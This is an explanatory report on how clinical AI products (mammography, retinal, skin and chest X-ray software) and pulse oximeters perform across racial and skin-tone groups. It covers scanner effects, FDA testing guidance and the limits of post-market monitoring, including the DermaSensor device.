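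The researchers, many of whom work for Google, saw no notable difference between the system and the first reader by ethnicity, age, breast density or deprivation. But even this study had few cancers in its smaller groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. At the study's average cancer rate, this group would have included about 20 women with cancer, so one woman's result may account for the whole gap.

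Two studies of DeepHealth software tested whole screening workflows. In one, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) used 306,839 mammography cases from three British centres to simulate replacing some second human readings with the software. Human double reading found 9.9 cancers per 1,000 White women and 8.0 per 1,000 other women. With the software, the rates were 9.6 or 9.7 for White women, depending on the workflow, and 7.9 for other women, so the difference between the groups changed very little.

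This design was unlikely to reveal a large gap. A second person still read every case on which the software disagreed with the first reader, so most of the software's mistakes would not have affected the result. Only one of the three centres recorded ethnicity, and the researchers combined Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity women into one group. If the software did worse in Black women and better in Asian women, the combined figure could hide both differences.

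The second study, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), examined the software in routine use in the United States. It compared 370,692 screening examinations done before 109 imaging sites adopted the software with 208,891 done afterwards. After adoption, radiologists saw the software's findings, and an expert reviewed suspicious cases that the first radiologist had cleared. Cancer detection rose by 20.4% in Black women, 21.8% in Hispanic women and 21.8% in White women.

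The relative gains in detection were nearly equal, but the published changes in recall and detection imply about four extra recalls for each extra cancer found in White women, six or seven in Black women and 14 in Hispanic women. These ratios are imprecise, and Louis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the software's effect between racial groups. Cancer is less common in Black and Hispanic women than in White women, which would raise the number of recalls per cancer even if the software worked equally well. Because the study compares two periods, other changes at the sites may have affected the results. Most of the researchers work for DeepHealth.

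*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a Duke University study, found a clearer gap in false alarms. The researchers selected 4,855 women whose three-dimensional mammograms showed no cancer and who had none in the next two years, so every AI flag was a false alarm. They balanced the sample so that each of four racial and ethnic groups made up 19% to 28% of it. The trade site DOTmed identified the product as iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0.

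After allowing for age and breast density, the odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.8) and 0.7 times as high for Asian women (0.5 to 0.9). If the software falsely flagged 10% of White women, these ratios would mean it falsely flagged about 14% of comparable Black women and 7% of comparable Asian women. The odds were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties. The product also predicts the risk of cancer within a year. On this score, the odds of a false alarm were 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for women with fatty breasts, though the interval is wide (1.3 to 5.8).

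All the women came from one academic centre, so differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the racial gap. If the software gives Black women higher scores whether or not they have cancer, it would also find more cancers in them, but the study could not test this because it included no women with cancer.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) also suggests that performance differs between groups. It covers women whose breasts had been altered by surgery or a biopsy. Its counts imply that, among women with a biopsy clip (a small metal marker), the software gave a false alarm to 6.1% of White women and 9.8% of other women. Among those who had had surgery, it gave a false alarm to 6.5% of White women and 8.6% of other women. These comparisons are not adjusted for age or breast density.

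The remedy for such a gap depends on its cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines a model that classified suspicious areas on mammograms. Race and age were linked to false alarms, but not after adjustment for breast density and other image features. That model would need better training on dense breasts. In the Duke study, the racial gap remained after adjustment for density, so something else must contribute to it.

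### How scanners create a racial gap

Radiologists' own false alarms vary with the mammography equipment. *Outcomes by Race in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that, among American women screened with ordinary digital mammograms, radiologists recalled 8.7% of Black women and 7.9% of White women. The gap reversed on the newer three-dimensional machines, where they recalled 6.8% of Black women and 7.4% of White women.

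In that study, 71% of White women's screens were on the newer machines, against 55% of Black women's. Combining all the screens gives recall rates of 7.7% for Black women and 7.5% for White women. From the combined figures alone, radiologists appear to have been slightly more likely to recall Black women, but on the newer machines they were less likely to.

The accuracy of AI software can depend heavily on which scanner took the image. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-dimensional version of iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. With one threshold for all images, sensitivity was 90.5% on both Siemens and GE scanners but 65.7% on a Philips scanner (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 80.9%). The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers. The software's median score was 3 out of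 100 for Philips images, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE.

The radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips scanner. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published a detailed account of them. Lowering the threshold for the Philips scanner alone raised the AI's sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below its sensitivity on the other two scanners.

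Suppose that 60% of the cancers in one racial group appear on Philips images, compared with 10% in another group, because the groups live near different clinics. Based on the Swiss figures, the software would find about 76% of cancers in the first group and 88% in the second. This 12-point gap is larger than any racial gap in the London study, even though race would have no effect on how the software read an image.

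An auditor can check for this by comparing groups within each type of scanner, but dividing the patients again leaves fewer cancers in each comparison. A gap caused by the scanner would still be harmful, because women in the first group would have more missed cancers. But the developer or hospital should then recalibrate the software for that scanner or stop using it there, since retraining on more images of the group from other machines might not help.

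Newer equipment does not necessarily give better results. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. A regulator who asked only for the manufacturer's name would miss this difference.

### Skin cancer

Skin cancer software has the most obvious reason to perform differently across groups, since it analyses the skin itself and most public collections of training images show light skin. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology software on a varied set of photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the software performed worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases, and that further training on selected images reduced the gap.

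Later work suggests a gap persists on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined studies and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin, or about seven more wrongly ranked pairs of lesions in every 100. The software also performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone photographs, so comparisons between groups need to use the same kind of image for each.

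Researchers usually classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model now several generations old, on 324 images with biopsy results. The model's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for melanoma were all significantly lower in types III to VI than in lighter skin.

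*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026) reports that four consumer applications, including ChatGPT, named the right diagnosis in 25.0% of attempts on skin types I and II, 22.1% on types III and IV, and 18.4% on types V and VI. With only 34 images in each group, the 6.6-point difference between the lightest and darkest skin could easily be chance. When the task was to separate cancers from harmless lesions, average sensitivity was 46.6%, and slightly lower, 42.7%, on the lightest skin. An application that misses more than half of all cancers is unsafe for every group, and a rule based only on gaps between groups would not exclude it.

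Clinical AI can also underperform on lighter skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm that was trained mainly on East Asian skin and performed poorly on White Americans. The same review reports that only 2.1% of the images in one assessment of public collections were labeled by skin type. Without such labels, developers cannot test performance by skin type.

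The scale used to classify skin tone may also be at fault. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that its inventor did not design it as a general measure of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether different raters assign the same type. If raters place some dark skin in a lighter category, the measured accuracy gap will usually be smaller than the true one. Reviews of the field have often ignored skin tone. Several of those covered in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, combined accuracy results without discussing it.

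The evidence on skin products is much weaker than the evidence on retinal products, and most of it concerns research models or consumer applications. No skin study here includes nearly as many patients as the London study or compares products on sale as directly.

### Chest X-rays

Underdiagnosis, in which software reports a sick patient as healthy, may delay treatment. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed historically underserved groups more often (cited in Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*). *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that several later studies of two large public collections of hospital X-rays found similar differences. Some found wider gaps where characteristics overlap, for example among Black women.

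Some labels in these datasets are wrong, so the measured gap could be too large or too small if hospitals recorded illness less accurately in one group. The same review reports that the models' internal calculations strongly encode patients' demographics even when developers do not supply them. The models may then use race as a shortcut, much as a melanoma model might rely on rulers in photographs to identify cancer.

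A program that leaves race out of its inputs falls outside the Section 1557 duties to find and reduce risks, but it can still treat groups differently. Only testing its results by group can show whether it does.

There is little public evidence on how the chest X-ray products that hospitals can buy perform across different groups. Walston and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of these products, and 24 reported performance for at least one demographic subgroup. That share was one of the highest for any kind of imaging, but most of the subgroup results were for sex or age.

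### How common the gaps are and whether anyone could predict them

Reviews of published studies cannot reliably show how often software performs worse in one group. Ojukwu and colleagues included 27 studies, but some examine emergency department waiting times or access to scans and do not test software. Striking gaps may also be easier to publish than findings of no difference. A finding of no significant difference may itself mean little if the study is small. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found none by race or breast density among 202 patients, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

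The London study avoids selective publication because its researchers reported every product that took part. For three of the eight products, sensitivity for referable disease differed by at least 5 percentage points between White and Black patients. This is the best available estimate of how often such gaps occur, though it covers one disease and one city. If sensitivity were 7 points lower for Black patients, the software would miss about 70 more people per 1,000 Black patients with referable disease than per 1,000 White patients with it. Most of those 70 would have mild disease, and many could still be identified at the next screening.

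An expert could have predicted some of these differences. Rudnicka and colleagues note that pigment in the retina might affect image quality, much as skin colour affects pulse oximeters. This suggests that sensitivity would be lower in Black patients, as it was for six products. But a buyer could not have predicted from this that the gap would be 7 points for DRISTi and 1 point for NEC, or that EyeArt and MONA would be slightly more sensitive in Black patients. Nor could a buyer have predicted that false alarms would be much more common in Black patients with EyeArt and much less common with DRISTi.

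Knowing what data the software was trained on is probably a better guide. It would have raised concern about dermatology software on dark skin and about the Philips scanner in Switzerland. However, companies often do not publish this information, and it can indicate a risk without showing its size. The results from Perth were better than expected for software used in a population unlike that of its developers.

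Performance gaps found in one population do not reliably appear in another, partly because group names mean different things in different countries. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system tended to give slightly too many high scores to Asian women in Britain, mostly at thresholds outside the range the screening services used. The product in the Duke study gave Asian women fewer false alarms. Besides the difference in software, most people classed as Asian on British official forms have family origins in south Asia, while the American category includes many people of Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese descent. Results for "Asian" patients in one country may therefore be a poor guide to performance in the other.

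Even a correction that works at one time may fail later. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold for Google's system with images from about 2016, then ran it on new patients at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect their care. At first the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

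They could see this problem quickly because recall rates become clear after a few hundred women. A correction for missed cancers in one ethnic group would be far harder to check. In the London trial, screening found cancers in 73 of 9,266 women, so a group that made up 10% of the women would have had about seven. If a developer used old data to lower the threshold for that group, and the correction stopped working when the hospital bought new scanners, the hospital could take years to see enough cancers to notice.

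## Pulse oximeters: a recommended subgroup test and what followed

The pulse oximeter is the closest device precedent for subgroup testing of clinical AI. In 2013, the FDA recommended that manufacturers include a few people with dark skin in their accuracy studies. Manufacturers have had more than a decade to follow that recommendation, and researchers have since measured how often the devices miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

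An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two in different proportions from blood without it, so the device can use the ratio to estimate saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on pigs in which pigment weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. The reading from pigmented skin therefore tends to stay too high as the patient's oxygen falls.

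### Two volunteers with dark skin

To test an oximeter, researchers lower the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers under controlled conditions and compare each reading with an arterial blood sample, the reference standard. FDA's 2013 guidance recommended including at least two volunteers with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. The international standard for oximeters required only ten people in total (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*), so a company could meet both by testing ten people, two of them with dark skin.

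Two people are too few because an oximeter's error differs from person to person. Suppose the average error varies by about 1.5 percentage points between people. If a company compares two volunteers with dark skin and eight with light skin, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points either way. A true gap of 1.5 points would be statistically significant in about one in five such studies. Taking more readings from the same two people would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

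The usual measure of accuracy would not reveal the gap either. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, which combines systematic and random error in one figure, and the usual limit is 3 points. Suppose an oximeter is right on average in light skin and its readings scatter by 2 points, so its error is 2.0. If it also reads 1.5 points too high in dark skin, its error there is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5, so it would pass even if every volunteer had dark skin.

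### Missed low oxygen in Black patients

Doctors first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Hospitals could hardly notice it in ordinary use, because detecting the error requires comparing the reading with an arterial blood sample, which oximeters are meant to make unnecessary.

In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an analysis of patients who had had both measurements within a short time. One group came from their own hospital and the other from several hospitals, and together they supplied about 48,000 pairs of readings from 8,675 White and 1,326 Black patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021). The researchers counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which seems safe. In the Michigan group this happened in 12%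 of readings from Black patients and 4% from White patients, and in the other group in 17% and 6% (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020).

*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, lists a blood oxygen level below 88% among the reasons for prescribing oxygen at home. It warns that a hospital may discharge a Black patient whose oximeter reads 92% but who is short of oxygen.

The researchers used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour and could include only patients ill enough to need arterial blood samples. But the finding has held up in other settings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black than in White veterans on general wards from 2013 to 2019. It also found that, after an accurate reading, Black patients' later readings were more likely to be wrong than White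 patients'.

Martin and colleagues tested five fingertip oximeter models, which the NHS had lent to people with COVID-19 at home, on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They measured skin colour directly, with a spectrophotometer. They had calculated that about 900 patients would give at least 90% power to detect a 1.5-point difference across skin tones. All five gave higher readings in darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average.

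Even a difference this small matters, because doctors and patients act on thresholds. The NHS advised people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or below, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings from patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of readings from patients with dark skin, depending on the model. To illustrate, if the true level is 92% and readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of them will exceed 94%. Adding 1.5 points to every reading raises that to about 40%.

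False alarms were less common among patients with darker skin, much as they were for some of the retinal products in London. At high oxygen levels all five models read too low, so the upward bias in darker skin brought those readings closer to the true values. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the pigment bias, so the gaps may be smaller in people using the same devices at home.

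### Treatment delays and other harm

The best evidence on treatment comes from *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which used the records of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals. Doctors gave remdesivir and dexamethasone to patients whose saturation fell below 94%. Among 8,635 patients whose oximeter readings on admission did not indicate a need for treatment, the odds that the device later failed to detect one were 46% higher for Black patients than for White patients (95% confidence interval 23% to 72%) and 18% higher for Hispanic patients (1% to 39%).

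Patients whose need for treatment the oximeter had missed received a drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose need it had shown. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high (1.4 to 4.2). They were not more likely to die, and their estimated risk of death was slightly lower. This may be because the other group was sicker, since a patient's true oxygen level was probably lower when both the oximeter and the blood sample showed low oxygen than when only the blood sample did. Doctors may also have treated the sicker patients faster, so the wrong reading may not explain the whole 0.8-hour delay.

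The delay after an oximeter error did not differ significantly by race, and the racial disparity came from how often the errors occurred. Because every patient in the analysis had a blood sample, Fawzy and colleagues could not count patients whose low oxygen nobody discovered, who may have fared worse.

Other studies do link missed low oxygen to deaths. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review, cites a study in which surgical patients with missed low oxygen had about three times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). But patients with dangerously low oxygen are sicker to begin with, and some would have died even with a correct reading. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which combined the available studies, found the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about racial differences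 in harm. It found suggestive evidence that when low oxygen is missed, Black patients receive treatment later than White patients.

A study published in November 2026 found a possible effect on the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes the study, by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows oxygen falling by a set amount. In two long-running studies, the share of disturbances that met a standard criterion, a 4% fall in oxygen, was lower in Black participants than in White participants, by 21% in one study and 20% in the other. If 50 of every 100 disturbances counted for White participants, about 40 would count for Black participants.

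When the researchers scored severity by changes in heart rate instead, they found no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with heart disease or death among Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores were not. This fits the pig experiments, since a device that responds too weakly to changes in oxygen will record smaller falls. However, race is only a rough guide to pigment, and the comparison cannot rule out other reasons for smaller falls in oxygen. Software trained to diagnose sleep apnoea from the oxygen-based counts will repeat their errors.

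### How manufacturers responded to the 2013 advice

Researchers led by Kadija Ferryman at Johns Hopkins University searched the public summaries of 767 oximeters that FDA cleared from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published the results in December 2024, and Sleep Review reports them:

| Period | Summaries | With at least one of the terms |
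|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013 to 2015, around the guidance | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016 to 2024, after the guidance | 268 | 67 (25%) |

The rise is too large to be due to chance, and the guidance is a plausible cause. Publicity after the 2020 study and FDA's public warning in February 2021 may also have contributed in the later years. Still, three-quarters of the summaries after 2015 did not mention the subject.

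The count is a rough measure of compliance. A company could have tested volunteers with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, and a summary could contain one of the terms without describing an adequate test. Many summaries described volunteers' skin only as "dark" or "light", or gave only their race or ethnicity. Audits that rely on FDA's summaries of AI devices have the same weakness.

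Compliance was poor, but even if every manufacturer had followed the recommendation, most would still have tested too few people with dark skin to detect a 1.5-point gap. The recommendation called for including them but set no limit on how much accuracy could differ between groups.

### The January 2025 draft

A week after the audit, FDA published a much more demanding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends testing at least 150 healthy volunteers and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings at true saturations from 70% to 100%.

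FDA recommends that researchers classify each volunteer's forehead on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones from light to dark. At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall in each of three bands, tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, so a study of 150 would have at least 38 people in the darkest band. Because people may disagree about which tone matches someone's skin, FDA also recommends an objective measure, the individual typology angle, which is calculated from instrument readings of the skin's lightness and yellowness. The angle falls as skin gets darker, and at least half of the darkest band should measure −50° or below. Otherwise, a company could fill the band with people at its lighter end.

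A device should meet three criteria:

- Its root mean square error across all volunteers is below 3 points.
- The average error differs between any two Monk bands by less than 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.
- The average error differs by less than the same limits across a 100° range of the typology angle, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

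The company should show each of these with statistical confidence, so a small sample would make a device more likely to fail. Under the 2013 advice, a company that tested two people with dark skin was unlikely to find a problem, and its device would go on sale. Under the draft, the whole confidence interval for the gap has to lie below the limit. With two people and the variation assumed above, the interval would extend to about 2.7 points even if the measured gap were zero, so the device would fail. With 38 people in each of the two bands, the margin of error would fall to about 0.7 points, and a device with a measured gap of up to about 0.8 would pass.

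Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points may be too loose. It is at the upper end of the gaps in their study, which were enough to cause large differences in how often oximeters missed low oxygen. The confidence requirement makes the limit stricter in practice, but a company could enrol more volunteers and pass with a true gap close to 1.5 points.

For a device that passes, FDA recommends a prominent statement on the packaging that it performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones, with details of the study. FDA also plans to list these devices on its website so that hospitals can choose them. Manufacturers of oximeters already on sale should collect the same kind of evidence, either in the laboratory or from patient records, and submit it. If only the label has changed, FDA generally intends to complete its review within 30 days. The labelling of every oximeter should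 warn that skin pigment can affect readings.

### Clearances without a final guidance

The 2025 draft will replace the 2013 guidance only when it becomes final, so FDA still advises including two volunteers with dark skin, or 15% of the group. FDA had planned to publish the draft in fiscal year 2024 but missed the date, Healthcare Dive reported. For fiscal year 2026, FDA put oximeters on its lowest-priority list, for documents still under construction. They have since moved up to the second tier of priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor.

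At least two large manufacturers have gone further. In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance of an oximetry system with a new signal processor and said its studies included people across the full range of skin tones. In July Philips announced clearance of a new clip sensor. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports the company's figures of a 1.6-point error overall and a difference of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. The second figure covers saturations from 85% to 100%, and pigment bias is usually larger below 85%.

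Philips said it designed its testing to comply with evolving guidance from FDA and international standards bodies, so the draft guidance seems to have had some influence before becoming final. Medtronic also pointed to a new edition of the international oximeter standard, published in 2026, and to growing attention to performance in defined skin tone groups. Both companies sell to hospitals, which can compare products and have read about the problem for years. A maker of cheap fingertip clips for home use has less reason to pay for a study of 150 people. The new clearances also do not improve the oximeters that hospitals already own.

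### Where a light sensor differs from a learned model

Part of the oximeter's history applies directly to clinical AI, though a learned model is a harder case in other respects. If a recommendation sets no standard for accuracy within a group, companies can follow it without protecting that group. Errors that only a second test reveals can also persist for decades after a product goes on sale, even when hospitals have the data to find them.

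Skin pigment physically affects oximeters in a known way, usually making readings too high for people with darker skin. FDA can therefore write one test for every manufacturer, using a single scale of skin pigment. AI can be more or less accurate for a given group, as it was among the retinal products in London, so a rule for AI has to cover several groups.

Oximeter studies also get far more information from each person than studies of cancer-detecting AI do. Researchers can safely lower a volunteer's oxygen and take 20 or more readings across the whole range, so 38 people with dark skin can be enough. They can't induce cancer in volunteers, so an AI developer has to find about 139 patients with the disease in each group to estimate sensitivity reasonably precisely.

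An oximeter's error comes from the device and the skin, so it should be broadly similar across hospitals, apart from differences in patients' circulation. But an AI model's accuracy can change with the scanner, so one test before sale is weaker evidence of later performance for an AI model than for an oximeter.

Manufacturers may be able to eliminate the pigment error by changing the light source. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the error to the range of wavelengths in ordinary oximeters' light, and calculate that single-wavelength light could minimise it. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the pigment error was no longer evident with lasers. When a clinical AI model misses disease in one group, its developer often has to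 find the cause before fixing it.

Some oximeters may combine both kinds of technology. The 2025 draft asks manufacturers to describe any machine learning they use to process the signal, and any correction for skin pigment. A device whose correction was trained on a few hundred volunteers could pass the laboratory test and still give inaccurate readings for patients unlike them, such as people with poor circulation.

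## Monitoring clinical AI after clearance

A regulator that lacks evidence about a group can authorise a product anyway and ask for the evidence later. Patients in the group then get the software sooner, and its everyday use produces the cases that a small study before sale could not. This approach protects them only if someone notices soon enough to help when the software misses more disease in their group. The tools for detecting this are adverse event reports, studies that the FDA requires after sale, registries and local validation.

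### Adverse event reports

Manufacturers must tell FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties and doctors' offices have none, though anyone may report voluntarily. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Few MAUDE reports concern AI. In November 2024, Lin and colleagues searched the database for the 691 AI devices whose public summaries they had read. They found 489 reports of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports involved 36 of the devices, and the other 655 had none.

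The 691 devices have certainly made more mistakes than have been reported. Suppose one product reads 100,000 mammograms a year, six women in every 1,000 have cancer, and the software finds 90% of the cancers. It would miss about 60 cancers a year. A few such products would soon miss more cancers than there are reports for all 691 devices.

A missed diagnosis counts as an adverse event, at least in principle. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* (2024) reproduces FDA's review of DermaSensor, a skin cancer device, in which FDA notes that missed cancers would be adverse events in real-world use. But a doctor who trusts a false negative result does not know it is wrong. If the cancer is found a year later at another clinic, the doctors there may not know that software was involved.

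Companies recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls were for software problems such as lost scans or wrong doses. Lin and colleagues list low sensitivity among the reasons for recalls, but not poorer performance in a group of patients.

FDA's reporting regulation calls for the patient's age, sex and weight, but not race. Even complete records would not give an error rate for each group, because nobody reports how many patients from each group the software examined. GAO had a similar difficulty in its study of withdrawn drugs.

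### Missed cases that nobody finds

Verification bias arises when patients get the reference test only if an earlier test flagged them. In ordinary use, patients the software flags get a biopsy or a specialist's examination, while those it clears usually go home. The hospital therefore finds nearly all the false alarms but few of the missed cases.

If every flagged patient gets the reference test, the sensitivity that the hospital calculates from its own records is

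apparent sensitivity = S ÷ [S + v(1 − S)]

where S is the true sensitivity and v is the share of missed patients whose disease the hospital later discovers. If v is 100%, the two figures are the same. If v is zero, the software appears to find every case, however many it misses.

Verification bias can also hide a gap between groups, because v depends on access to care. Someone with a regular doctor and good insurance is more likely to come back when symptoms persist. The table shows an invented example.

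| | True sensitivity | Missed patients later diagnosed at the hospital | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with good access to care | 90% | 20% | 98% |
| Group with poor access to care | 70% | 5% | 98% |

The software misses three times as many cases in the second group, but the hospital's records show the same performance in both. If the difference in access were slightly larger, the software would appear to perform better in the second group.

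A hospital can correct for this by giving the reference test to a random sample of the patients whom the software clears, but the sample has to be large. Suppose the software evaluates 12,000 patients from a group, 120 of them have the disease, and the software has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It clears 10,728 people, of whom 36 have the disease, or about one in 300. To find ten of the missed cases, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 people. If an expert can do this by rereading an image, at 2 to 15 minutes each, the work takes 100 to 750 hours. If the reference standard is a biopsy, few healthy people would agree to it.

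The alternative is to wait for the disease to become apparent. Researchers can link the software's results to a cancer registry, a database of every cancer diagnosed in a region, and count the patients who were diagnosed with cancer after the software found none. This works but takes years. The follow-up by Kelly and colleagues lasted 39 months.

### How long the cases take to accumulate

Suppose a hospital uses a product on 2,000 eligible patients a month, 12% of whom belong to the group in question, and 1% of patients have the disease. The hospital sees 2,000 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 2.4 cases a month from the group, so it would need 58 months to reach the 139 cases required to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. Fifty such hospitals pooling their data would see 120 cases a month and need about five weeks.

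| Group's share of patients | Patients with the disease | Cases a month at one hospital | Time to 30 cases, one hospital | Time to 139 cases, one hospital | Time to 139 cases, fifty hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 24 | 5 weeks | 6 months | 4 days |
| 12% | 1% | 2.4 | 13 months | 58 months | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 12.5 years | 58 years | 14 months |

Thirty cases are enough to detect a severe failure fairly reliably. A single hospital could therefore learn within about a year that software was failing badly in a group that makes up 12% of its patients, but it could never learn this about a group that makes up 1%.

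Pooling also reduces the number of patients harmed while hospitals collect the evidence. If the software's sensitivity in the group is 70% rather than the expected 90%, it will miss about 28 more patients than expected in every 139 cases. Fifty hospitals that pool their data to reach 139 cases will have about 28 of these additional misses in total, compared with about 1,390 if each hospital collects its own 139 cases.

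All these times assume that the hospitals find every case, including those the software missed. For a cancer that takes years to become apparent, the follow-up takes much longer than collecting the cases.

### Studies that FDA requires after sale

FDA can make a further study a condition of approval for a device that takes the PMA route, but few AI devices do. For devices that reach the market by De Novo or 510(k), FDA can include this requirement in the special controls for that type of device. A 2022 FDA paper for an advisory panel lists post-market surveillance and patient registries as examples of special controls. FDA can also order a study of a particular device under section 522 of the device law, for instance when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

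Orders under section 522 are rare. FDA's public list had 22 active orders in April 2026, for all device types combined. In June 2026 FDA still rated progress as inadequate on a jaw implant study it had ordered in February 2011, and an endoscope study ordered in January 2020 was delayed. In August 2026 FDA still classed two studies required as a condition of approval as delayed, one of an artificial ankle and one of a telescope implanted in the eye, although it had approved the devices in 2009 and 2010.

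These entries show that a company can keep a product on sale for more than 15 years without completing the study that FDA asked for. They do not show the share of studies that finish on time, because a list of active orders leaves out most of the studies that went well. A company has a strong reason to finish a study quickly when it cannot sell the product until the study is done, and it loses that reason after authorisation.

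Companies that use a registry do not need to recruit patients for a separate study, because the registry records everyone who receives a device and what happens to them. For example, FDA lists a registry-based study of one of Abbott's replacement heart valves. Registries suit heart valves because each patient has one operation on a known date, and later problems usually bring the patient back to a hospital. A registry for diagnostic software would have to include the many thousands of people who received a negative result, and record each person's race and sex, the software's score and any later diagnosis. Without these people, it would have the same verification bias as a hospital's own records.

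### DermaSensor

The FDA authorised DermaSensor by the De Novo route on 12 January 2024, before there was much evidence about its performance in people with darker skin. The handheld probe shines light on a mole or other skin lesion, and an algorithm analyses the light that comes back and reports either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The device is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients with lesions that already look suspicious.

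The main study took place at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia. Doctors biopsied every lesion, whatever the device's answer, so the study avoided verification bias. Innolitics' copy of FDA's review gives these figures:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients | 1,005 |
| White patients | 976 (97.1%) |
| Black patients | 7 |
| Patients with skin types IV to VI | 276 (27.5%) |
| Patients with skin type VI, the darkest | 18 |
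| Lesions | 1,579 |
| Cancers and severely abnormal moles | 224 |
| Melanomas and severely abnormal moles | 48 |
| Those 48 found in skin types IV to VI | 12 |

More than a quarter of the patients had skin types IV to VI, although fewer than 3% were not White. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it burns and tans, so White people who tan easily often count as type IV. A company can therefore report good results for "types IV to VI" after testing hardly any Black patients. Of the 1,067 patients whose data were used to train the algorithm, five were recorded as Black and three as having type VI skin, though race was unknown for 250 and skin type for 367.

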